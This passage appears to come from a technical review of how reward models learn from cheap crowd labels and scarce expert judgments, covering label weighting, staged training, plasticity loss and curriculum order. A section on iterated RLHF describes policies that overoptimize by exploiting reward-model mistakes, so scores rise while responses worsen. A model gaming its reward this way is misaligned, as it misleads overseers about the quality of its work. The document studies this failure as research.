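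The model trained on equally weighted votes had a test loss of 0.6631 on the STEM pairs. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these judgments from ordinary users' votes. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.5572, and the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct response rose from about 52% to 57%. Part of the gain may come from less overconfident scores, because loss depends on confidence as well as on correct rankings.

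The equal-weight model had no STEM pairs to train on, while the weighted model benefited indirectly from thousands of them. The comparison therefore shows that expert labels can be useful without being in the training set, but it doesn't show that weighting is the best way to use them.

Weighting also beat methods that score each cheaply labeled pair once and discard the lowest scorers. On the same votes, its loss was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of these methods, and it led by 0.025 to 0.033 on three other sets of cheap labels. When the methods kept only 10% of the votes, their test losses rose above 1. The votes kept by one method favored the shorter response in 81% of pairs, compared with 40% in the full set, so filtering had introduced a new spurious link between length and preference.

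In an experiment more useful for a developer, Driss and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of STEM pairs between training and weighting. They varied that number from a quarter of the 6,796 pairs to all of them, and also used about 33,000 Arena votes. They compared training on all the available STEM pairs, using them all to set weights, and reserving 250 for weighting while training on the rest. Reserving 250 gave the lowest test loss for every number of pairs tested. At the $32 a pair from *JudgmentBench*, those 250 pairs would cost $8,000.

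Whether this result is evidence against staged training depends on how the researchers trained on the STEM pairs, and the paper is unclear about this. Its list of methods describes the baseline as training on the cheap data and then fine-tuning on the target data. But in its description of the experiment, the STEM pairs go into "ordinary training" with a base of votes, which sounds like pooling. The appendices list the settings for most experiments but not for this one.

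| Comparison | What weighting competed with | Design of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Cheap labels, then expert labels | Staged |
| STEM loss of 0.6631 | Arena votes only | Neither, since no expert labels entered training |
| Division of a STEM budget | Arena votes and STEM pairs | Unclear |
| Tests on larger models | 45,000 Arena votes mixed with 5,000 STEM pairs | Pooled |
| Human and AI-judge labels | Both kinds in one run | Pooled |

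The theorems give clear evidence against staged training, but the tests on reward models give clear evidence only about pooling. Weights learned with the small model also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a developer could learn the weights with little compute and reuse them in a larger run.

The researchers mixed 45,000 human votes from Arena with 110,000 labels from an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. When all labels had equal weight, training on the votes alone gave a better reward model than training on the mixture. Banerjee and colleagues found something similar when they pooled the two kinds of data. With learned weights, the mixture gave the best reward model of all.

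The test set, called Expert, consists of Arena votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts. Ordinary users cast these votes and nobody had checked their qualifications, so the votes are cheap labels in the sense used here. The set is also small, with only 547 pairs. When the researchers used the matching 3,000 target pairs to weight all 155,577 votes, the first few updates helped, but later ones fitted peculiarities of the target pairs and increased the test loss. A developer therefore needs some expert pairs to decide when to stop, in addition to those that set the weights; Driss and colleagues used 100 for this purpose.

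### An older comparison of all three designs

An earlier paper, *Fidelity-Weighted Learning* (Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2017), did compare staged, mixed and weighted training directly. It trained small neural networks to rank documents for a search query and to classify the sentiment of sentences. Simple formulas, such as counts of matching words, supplied the cheap labels, and people supplied the accurate ones.

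Their method first trains a network on the cheap labels. It then trains a second model on the accurate labels and uses it to relabel all the data, with an uncertainty estimate for each item. Finally, it trains the network on the new labels, taking smaller steps where the uncertainty is high. Higher scores are better in the table.

| Training | Document ranking (Robust04) | Sentiment (SemEval-14) |
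|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels only | 0.179 | 0.631 |
| Cheap labels only | 0.270 | 0.672 |
| Alternating between the two | 0.276 | 0.703 |
| Cheap, then accurate | 0.281 | 0.708 |
| Cheap, then relabeled data | 0.298 | 0.720 |
| The same, weighted by certainty | 0.312 | 0.747 |

Alternating is a form of pooling that repeats the scarce accurate labels. Staged training did slightly better than alternating on these two tests, but the differences were not statistically significant, and alternating did slightly better on a second document collection. The choice between staging and pooling mattered much less than using the accurate labels to correct and weight the cheap ones. In document ranking, correcting the cheap labels provided about half of the improvement over staged training, and weighting them provided the other half.

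These networks lacked the knowledge that a pretrained language model brings to reward modeling, and their cheap labels came from formulas, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over.

### The expert set must test the error

The lesson of the two-feature model also applies to weighting. Suppose the only expert example is (1, 0), with a score of 1. The careful raters' labels and the hasty raters' labels both lead to the right score for it, so the example gives no reason to give either group more weight.

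Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, showed the same dependence in a reward model. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and changed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. They then estimated how much each training pair raised or lowered the model's loss on a separate, trusted set, and flagged the pairs that raised it most.

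When the trusted set consisted of pairs in which the better response was short, the method ranked an altered pair above an unaltered one 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It worked less well with a trusted set that included pairs of all kinds. With trusted pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the figure was 62%. Which pairs were used mattered more than how many, because as few as 50 were enough for accurate detection. For labels that favored flattery, which is harder to recognize than length, the method reached 71%.

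Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. People who rechecked the 100 most suspicious pairs judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is good at finding suspicious labels, but automatically reversing all 100 would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38. Giving suspicious labels less weight or sending them to an expert is safer.

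Both fine-tuning and weighting therefore depend on the developer suspecting length bias and including pairs that expose it. An error that nobody thought to test for can remain after either one. Finding informative pairs for experts to judge is part of deciding how to spend the budget.

### When cheap labels speed up expert training

The theorem against staged training compares it with ideal selection, but staged training can look very good when compared with using expert labels alone. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) analyzes a two-stage method in which one model learns useful features from cheap labels, and a second model then learns from the expert labels with those features as an extra input.

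With n expert labels alone, the avoidable error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Robinson and colleagues proved that training first on enough cheap labels can improve this to about 1/n, so halving the error takes only twice as many expert labels. The number of cheap labels must grow at least with the square of n, so a thousand expert labels would require on the order of a million cheap ones. If the cheap labels are continuous scores instead of categories, the number must grow with the fourth power of n, which would mean about a trillion.

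Their experiments with photographs fit the theory. The noisy labels came from another network that was about 90% accurate. With accurate labels alone, doubling their number cut the error by about 27%. When the number of noisy labels grew with the square of the number of accurate ones, so that each doubling of accurate labels also brought roughly four times as many noisy labels, the error fell by about 49% per doubling. Purely random label noise gave a smaller improvement, about 43% per doubling.

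The theorem assumes that some set of features works well for both kinds of label and, together with the original input, nearly determines the expert's answer. Crowd and expert judgments of everyday writing may meet this condition. But if no crowd worker notices a drug interaction, training on crowd labels won't teach the model the relevant feature, and the model would have to learn it in the expert stage.

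The two theories also differ in what the expert labels have to determine. In the bound from Robinson and colleagues, the error grows with the number of adjustable weights in the second stage, so the method suits a small model on top of fixed features. Driss and colleagues assume more weights than expert labels, in which case fine-tuning leaves part of the old error in place. In most reward models, all the features change during the expert stage, and neither theory describes how much of the early training then persists.

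### The limits of cheap labels alone

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two ways a capable model might correct biased cheap labels without any expert labels. In weak training, the strong model learns directly from the weak labels, as in most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues. In label refinement, the strong model is given some weak labels as examples, writes better labels of its own, and then trains on those.

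In this mathematical setting, a model answers each request by drawing on one of several hidden concepts, such as different personas or standards of judgment. The strong model has learned every concept but uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak labels show roughly which concept the task requires, but they contain errors. Under these assumptions, both methods leave an error that more data cannot remove.

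Training on weak labels reproduces their errors. Refinement avoids much of this because the strong model writes new labels, but the model can infer the wrong concept from the examples. If it infers the right concept for 90% of requests, the labels for the other 10% follow the wrong standard, and collecting more requests doesn't reduce that share.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does reach the right answer. It separates the strong model's behavior into concepts, uses the weak labels only to identify which concepts the task needs, and takes the answers from the strong model. As in the work of Driss and colleagues, the labels are more useful for choosing among other data than as answers to copy. The procedure works only if the concepts are distinct enough to separate and the weak labels are accurate enough to match each concept to its counterpart.

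They tried a rough version in which GPT-4o-mini had to adopt a persona. Weak training made its answers less accurate, and refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. Sorting the strong model's outputs into clusters and training on the cluster most similar to the weak labels preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The experiment assumed just one desirable and one undesirable persona, which are much easier to separate than the many overlapping standards behind a crowd's votes.

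## Experiments on whether early training leaves lasting effects

Theory doesn't yet predict how much effect early training still has after a typical reward model is trained on expert judgments, but researchers have measured such lasting effects in other neural networks, mostly image classifiers and networks that control simulated robots. They train a network in stages and compare it with one that skipped the first stage or started over.

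Early training can leave a lasting error in at least three ways, and each has its own remedy.

| What went wrong | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The network never learned a feature it needs | A new scoring layer, trained on labels that depend on the feature, still does badly | Retrain all layers on data that require the feature, if necessary from an earlier saved copy |
| The network learned the feature but relies more on a spurious one | A new scoring layer does well | Retrain the scoring layer or the whole network on examples that separate the two features |
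| The network has become slow to change, or learns less from new data than a fresh one would | A fresh network does better with the same data, even if the early labels were correct | Start again from the original weights, or shrink the weights and add noise |

### Features the network never learned

Kittens have a critical period in their first weeks: if they can't see clearly then, they may never develop normal sight, even if their eyes recover. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested for a similar period in a network that names the object in a small photograph. They blurred the photographs for the first part of training, then gave the network 160 more passes over the sharp versions. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the finished network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp photographs. In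 another test, they blurred the photographs for 40 passes, starting at different points in training. Early blur did the most harm, and late blur had almost no effect.

The damage depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the class names, for example by labeling every cat a truck, did no lasting damage. Replacing the photographs with random noise did some damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail.

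The shuffled names are the flaw most similar to wrong labels, so the network's recovery from them is encouraging. But a network trained on shuffled names still has to distinguish cats from trucks, so it learns the features it will need later and only has to change how the last layer uses them. Crowd labels resemble blur when a model can fit them without learning the right features. For example, if no crowd worker notices drug interactions, the model can predict the crowd's labels without learning to detect them.

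The researchers also measured how strongly each layer affected the output. In a network trained on sharp photographs, the middle layers had the most effect, but early training on blurred photographs made the top layer dominant. The middle layers became dominant again if the blur ended soon enough, but if it lasted too long, the layers' relative effects hardly changed, however many sharp photographs followed. Early blur harmed deeper networks more. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same effect in a type of network simple enough to analyze mathematically, so it does not depend on the details of modern image classifiers.

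Reward models start from a better position than these networks, which began with random weights. A pretrained language model has already been trained on text about drug interactions, and training on cheap labels leaves the text of each response intact. Late blur did little harm, so training on cheap labels after pretraining may also come too late to do this kind of damage, though this is only an analogy. AISI's *Learning Theory*, another research agenda from the institute, notes a lack of systematic research on critical periods and asks which capabilities have them.

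### Features the network learned but outweighs

A network can also learn the right feature and still give the wrong answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes. In 95% of the training images, water birds appear over water and land birds over land, so a network can do well by relying on the background. An ordinary network averaged 98.1% accuracy, but only 74.9% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

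The network had nevertheless learned to recognize birds. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was about 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. They then replaced the network's last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They repeated this on three other tasks, two of which used text.

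| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

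The averages fell because the spurious feature predicts the right answer on most items. A developer who corrects a reward model's preference for length should therefore expect a lower score on a crowd-labeled test set.

All four networks were pretrained, as reward models are, and the text tasks used BERT, an early language model. The gains on text were large, but smaller than on images. To do the same with a reward model, the developer would keep the other layers unchanged and train a new scoring layer on pairs in which experts prefer the longer response half the time. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, so a few hundred pairs might be enough if training also penalizes large weights.

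Retraining the last layer fails if the network hasn't learned the necessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the correct label. When the digit also predicted the label every time, the network learned too little about vehicles for a new last layer to help. When the digit predicted the label 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover almost all of the lost accuracy. So a network may learn the right features even from a cheap, strongly biased dataset if it contains some exceptions. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious features.

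### Biases that survive clean data

Later training can correct a bias learned earlier only if the new data expose it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained a network on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the network on other image tasks with no yellow squares in the training data. Afterward, adding a square to a test image was more likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one than it was for a network that had never seen the squares. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the last layer, but some of it remained when they retrained the whole network.

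As in the two-feature example, the new examples provide no signal to change a weight they never test. The number of squares in the first dataset had no consistent effect on how much of the bias carried over, so a rare bias in cheap labels could persist as much as a common one.

Salman and colleagues then put yellow squares at random on images of every class in the second dataset, so that the square did not predict the class. Retraining the whole network now removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. This seems to conflict with the Waterbirds result, possibly because the square affected many of the network's internal features at once, including those the new task needed, so that no choice of weights in the last layer could avoid it. In Waterbirds, the features for birds and backgrounds were easier to separate. A developer could retrain the scoring layer first,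 which takes minutes, and then retrain the other layers if the error remains.

Naturally occurring biases persisted too. In one experiment, the first dataset showed people next to dogs but never next to cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the network was still highly sensitive to whether a person was in the picture. In another, a network learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones. It kept the association after the researchers retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

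Their last experiment comes closest to weak lock-in. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset responded to a yellow circle, which is associated with tennis balls in ImageNet. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10, which contains no tennis balls, didn't respond to the circle, so the error was left over from pretraining.

Real reward models have biases that could persist in this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models used to judge responses preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases tested, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traced these biases to the training data but did not test whether later training on expert judgments would remove them.

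### Networks that learn less from new data

Early training can do harm even when every early label is correct. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) compared an image classifier trained on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it (a "warm start") with a fresh network trained on all the data from the beginning.

| Dataset | Fresh network | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
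| CIFAR-10 (10 types of object) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

In their main example, both networks fitted the training data perfectly, so the warm-started network could still learn the examples, but it did less well on new images. Even a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to lower its accuracy on new images. Logistic regression, a single-layer model, lost less than one percentage point on every dataset, probably because its training loss has just one minimum.

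Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but then training took about as long as starting over, and the final weights bore little resemblance to those from the first stage. The network did well by forgetting its early training. Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before the second stage, each weight θ becomes

λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.6, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3 plus a small random number. In a test where new images arrived 1,000 at a time, networks adjusted this way were as accurate as networks trained from scratch and trained much faster. Shrinking the weights usually preserves the network's answers but makes it less confident. The old examples then produce larger updates again, so the new examples no longer dominate training.

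The experiment more relevant to a developer with few expert labels used two different datasets. A warm start often helped when the second dataset was small, but a fresh network frequently did better once that dataset passed a certain size. When the datasets were very different, a fresh network sometimes did better at every size. This fits the reward-model experiments, in which web votes helped most when later labels were scarce. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two options, so a developer could use it without knowing the size at which a fresh network starts to do better. Nobody appears to have tried it between training a reward model on cheap labels and training it on expert ones, and a pretrained language model might lose useful knowledge if the weights shrink too far.

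Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) produced a much more extreme effect in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After it had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then continued training as usual. The robot had still not recovered after collecting almost a million more data points.

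No developer would train a reward model this way on cheap labels, which usually get one pass. The risk is greater if the developer starts with a small expert set and repeats it many times. The researchers also found milder harm at more realistic settings. With nine updates for each new data point, the robot again learned poorly. But a fresh copy of the same system quickly approached the best possible performance when trained on the data the robot had collected, which showed that the problem was in the trained network rather than the data.

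To fix this, they periodically reset some or all of the layers and kept the stored data. This raised the typical scores of three learning algorithms by 26% to 34%. Discarding the data as well was very harmful. A developer who suspects the same problem in a reward model should restart the model but keep all the labels.

A network trained in many stages can lose most of its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained one network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which required it to distinguish two types of object in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a model with no hidden layers. Researchers call this effect "loss of plasticity". It differs from forgetting because the network does badly on the new task, not on old ones.

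A follow-up paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), shows that this effect can take a lot of training to appear. The researchers trained a network to recognize five types of object, then repeatedly added five more and retrained it on all of them. Until it reached 40 types, the network did better than one trained from scratch, but by 100 types it was 5% less accurate. Many units in the damaged networks had become almost inactive. Penalizing large weights, adding noise, or continually resetting a few little-used units prevented much or all of the loss.

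A reward model trained in two stages, first on crowd labels and then on expert judgments, is near the beginning of such a sequence, where earlier training still helped. A developer who updates the same reward model every week for years has more reason to worry about the effects of earlier training.

### Whether large pretrained models behave the same way

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

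At first, training on other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually all of them began to get worse, although the changes were small. The largest model's measure of learning speed improved by more than 1.5% before the decline began. Larger models lasted longer, according to the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token stages before the decline. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives about 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, it gives about 9 trillion. Three of the smaller models also declined when all the languages were mixed from the start, so the cause can't be only the switch from one language to another.

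These figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested, but they fit separate evidence from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter models in that paper did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent harm at that amount. The paper's theoretical analysis implies that the harm is greatest when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are misaligned.

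The cheap-label stage of reward model training is short by comparison. If a preference pair has 1,000 tokens, 100,000 pairs have 0.1 billion, or one 18,000th of the 1.8 trillion at which a model with 1 billion parameters should begin to decline. The amount of training on cheap labels alone is therefore unlikely to make a reward model slow to change. Long pretraining could, but it would affect a staged model and a fresh one alike, because both start from the same language model. That would make expert labels less effective, but it would not be lock-in by cheap labels.

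A developer can still benefit from choosing a base model that adapts well. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that penalizing large weights more strongly during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. A base model's prediction error therefore doesn't fully predict how good a reward model it will make.

Pretraining can also leave a bias in the reward model's judgments. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships,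 such as "love" and "family". The underlying language models already differed in the same way.

The researchers then trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma on identical preference pairs with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two families narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. At the $32 a pair from *JudgmentBench*, 100,000 expert pairs would cost $3.2 million.

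This is direct evidence that an earlier stage of training can have a lasting effect on a reward model. However, that stage was pretraining on a huge amount of text, so a brief stage of training on cheap labels might have a much weaker effect. The preference pairs may also have rarely compared freedom with love, in which case training on them would have done little to change the model's bias. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, and updating the whole model might have narrowed the gap further. The results also complicate the test for lock-in, because even a fresh model trained only on expert labels has biases.

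### Restarting or continuing in RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared restarting with continuing in a setting much closer to this report's. Developers often repeat RLHF in rounds. In each round, the current language model (the policy) generates new pairs of responses, people label them, and the developer trains a new reward model and uses its scores to train the policy. Overoptimization is a common failure in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores rise while its responses get worse.

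The researchers ran four rounds with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, this model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels. The policy had 410 million parameters. After each round, the researchers could check the policy's responses against the large model's scores, which they treated as the truth.

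They varied how much each round took over from the previous ones:

- **Labels:** the new reward model trained on the latest labels, on a sample from all rounds, or on all the labels so far.
- **Policy:** the policy restarted from its original weights, continued from the last round, or started from a point between the two.

Training on all the labels gave the best results. Every version did better than a single round, where the policy's true score eventually fell below zero as training continued. Restarting the policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered; their average true scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from an intermediate point helped on average, but the policies that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

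The reward model restarted from the same weights in every round. The study therefore supports retraining a reward model on all the labels, but it did not compare this with continuing to train the old one. All the labels came from one source, and none came from a crowd or from experts. The clear evidence of a lasting effect is about the policy, which had trained for thousands of steps on flawed scores and whose outputs had become much less varied.

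### Lock-in through the data

One could argue from these results that lock-in is never permanent, because a developer who keeps every label and the original language model can discard a reward model with persistent errors and train another after reordering or reweighting the labels. At worst, a bad training order costs one more training run, which is usually cheap compared with thousands of expert labels. The robot experiment supports this argument, since a new system learned well from the data of one that had failed.

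The argument holds for errors in the weights, but cheap labels also affect which responses the experts see. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on crowd labels that favor length, uses it to train the policy, and then pays experts to compare the policy's responses. The policy writes long answers to almost everything, so the experts can say which of two long answers is more accurate, but they rarely get the chance to prefer a short one.

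Suppose the better response was clearly shorter in 30% of pairs before RLHF, but in only 4% afterward. Out of 500 expert pairs, 20 instead of 150 would then count against the preference for length. Restarting the reward model doesn't change those numbers. If the developer trains it on all the labels, the 20 expert pairs have to outweigh the same crowd labels as before. If the developer uses only the expert labels, the new model has little evidence about length and may keep whatever preference the language model started with.

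Two of the experiments count against this reply. Nikishin and colleagues expected a failing robot to collect poor data, but its data was good enough to train a fresh system. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, the policies wrote all the new pairs after the first round, and the reward models still became more accurate each round. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model also makes the flaw easier to see. If the policy sometimes writes absurdly long answers and sometimes reasonable ones, experts will reject the absurd ones, and the next reward model can learn from those judgments.

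This correction depends on variety in the responses, because a preference label on two equally long responses contains no information about length. The robot, by contrast, received a correct reward for everything it tried. Long RLHF training tends to make a policy's responses more alike, as happened to the policies that continued from round to round. Lock-in through the data is therefore most likely when the developer trains the policy heavily on cheap labels before any expert sees its responses.

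To fix this, the developer can keep the original policy and draw some of the expert pairs from it, or pair the original policy's responses with the trained policy's so that only one response in each pair has the flaw. Generating new responses costs little, but retraining the reward model does not recover money spent on expert judgments of uninformative pairs.

None of these experiments shows how large the effect is in practice. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the closely related question of how training behaves when the policy's improvement changes the data it learns from. To measure the effect, researchers could have experts judge equal numbers of response pairs from the original policy and from one trained on cheap labels. They could then train a reward model on each set, starting from the same language model, and compare the two reward models on pairs in which the longer response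 is worse.

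## Experiments on the order and difficulty of training examples

A developer who keeps every label can retrain a reward model in any order. Researchers call the deliberate choice of an order curriculum learning, after the way schools teach simple material first. They have tested three kinds of order that are easy to confuse:

- **Easy to hard:** pairs with an obvious winner come first, then close calls.
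- **Noisy to clean:** labels with many errors come first, then accurate ones.
- **General to specialized:** everyday requests come first, then the subject the developer cares about, such as tax law.

Training on crowd labels and then on expert labels may follow all three orders at once, but evidence for one order isn't necessarily evidence for the others. People make fewer mistakes on easy items, so sorting crowd labels from easy to hard also tends to sort them from clean to noisy. Evidence for training on easy items first can therefore count against training on noisy labels first.

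### When order makes a difference

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test when ordering examples by difficulty helps. They rated an image as easy if networks that had not trained on it usually classified it correctly. Each run started with some of the images and added the rest over time, beginning with the easiest, the hardest or a random selection. They tested each order with 180 schedules for adding images.

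In runs of normal length, about 100 passes over the data, no order was reliably better than ordinary shuffling. Many schedules beat the average shuffled run, but the best schedules did no better than the best of several hundred shuffled runs.

Easy-first training did help in shortened runs of five passes or one, but hard-first training did not. Reward models usually train for one pass, so the short runs are the closer comparison, although reward models have already learned far more before that pass than these networks had.

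Easy-first training also won by a wide margin when the researchers scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used the mislabeled images. Images with wrong labels look difficult, so they came last in the order, and these schedules ended before reaching them. At those two noise levels, the benefit came from leaving out the mislabeled images, not from the order of the correctly labeled images.

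*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) studies a simple network that sees each example once. Training on easy examples first made the network learn faster but barely changed its final performance. Training on hard examples first worked better only when the training settings were poor, so a surprising result about order may be a sign of bad tuning.

### From noisy to trusted translations

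Machine translation, like reward modeling, mixes cheap and scarce data, since the web supplies huge numbers of faulty sentence pairs. In *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection* (2018), Wang, Watanabe and colleagues trained models on about 300 million English-French sentence pairs from the web. They also had 5,500 higher-quality pairs, which they call trusted data.

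They used the trusted pairs to measure how noisy each web pair was. They trained a small model on the web pairs, then fine-tuned a copy of it on the trusted pairs. The noise score of a sentence x with translation y is

noise = log p(y | x) before fine-tuning − log p(y | x) after fine-tuning.

A positive score means that the translation became less likely after the model had seen trusted data. The main model then trained only on web pairs, and the share it could draw on halved every 1.1 million steps until only the cleanest fifth remained. For comparison, another model trained on an increasingly noisy selection. The results are BLEU scores, which measure similarity to a human translation on a scale up to 100.

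| Training | News | News discussions | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pairs in random order | 31.6 | 30.7 | 37.2 |
| Random order, then the trusted pairs | 34.0 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| Increasingly clean web pairs | 35.2 | 35.6 | 46.9 |
| Increasingly noisy web pairs | 32.6 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| Random order, then the cleanest 20% | 34.3 | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Random order, then the cleanest 80%, 40% and 20% in turn | 34.4 | 34.6 | 45.6 |

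Ending training with the cleanest pairs beat ending with the noisiest by 2.6 to 6.0 points, and beat fine-tuning on the trusted pairs by 1.2 to 2.2 points. As in the work of Driss and colleagues, the few trusted pairs helped more as a guide to using the cheap data than as training data.

However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two models also trained on different pairs. Both began with the whole collection, then one narrowed to the cleanest fifth and the other to the noisiest. No model trained on only the cleanest fifth from the start, so the experiment can't show whether including the noisy pairs in the first stage helped. The last two rows suggest that moving from noisy to clean in small steps is unnecessary, since going straight from the whole collection to the cleanest fifth worked just as well.

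The gains were smaller when the cheap data was cleaner. With a cleaner collection of 36 million pairs, fine-tuning on the trusted pairs changed nothing, and selecting increasingly clean data added only 0.4 to 0.7 points. If crowd labels in a subject are already good, the expert stage will probably add similarly little.

### Small steps at the end of training

A model tends to remember its most recent examples best, because later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. This favors putting the expert labels last. But most training runs also reduce the learning rate as they go, and the size of each update depends on it:

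new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 crowd pairs and then 1,000 expert pairs in a single run, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The expert pairs make up the last 1% of the run, where the learning rate averages about 0.5% of its peak, compared with 50% over the whole run. If all gradients were the same size, each expert pair would move the model about a hundredth as far as an average pair.

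Developers reduce the learning rate during training because smaller steps average out the noise in individual examples. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that a straight-line decay to zero consistently worked best in ordinary language-model training. One model trained this way reached a lower loss than it did with 2.5 times as much data and a decay to a tenth of the peak rate. A schedule that is ideal for shuffled data can still be a bad one when the best examples come last, because the steps are smallest by then.

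Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality by an automatic score. In some runs they kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights of the last six saved versions, which reduces noise, as decay does, but doesn't shrink the steps. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

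| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout the run (cosine decay) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Benchmark differences this small are noisy, and the first row doesn't fit the theory well. The loss on held-out high-quality text shows the conflict more clearly. Sorted text gave a much lower loss than shuffled text with a constant learning rate, but a higher one with cosine decay. A milder decay also helped, and the best schedule for sorted text cut the learning rate by a factor of about three, compared with 300 for the standard schedule. Milder decay and averaging together raised the benchmark average by 1.64 points over shuffled text with the standard schedule.

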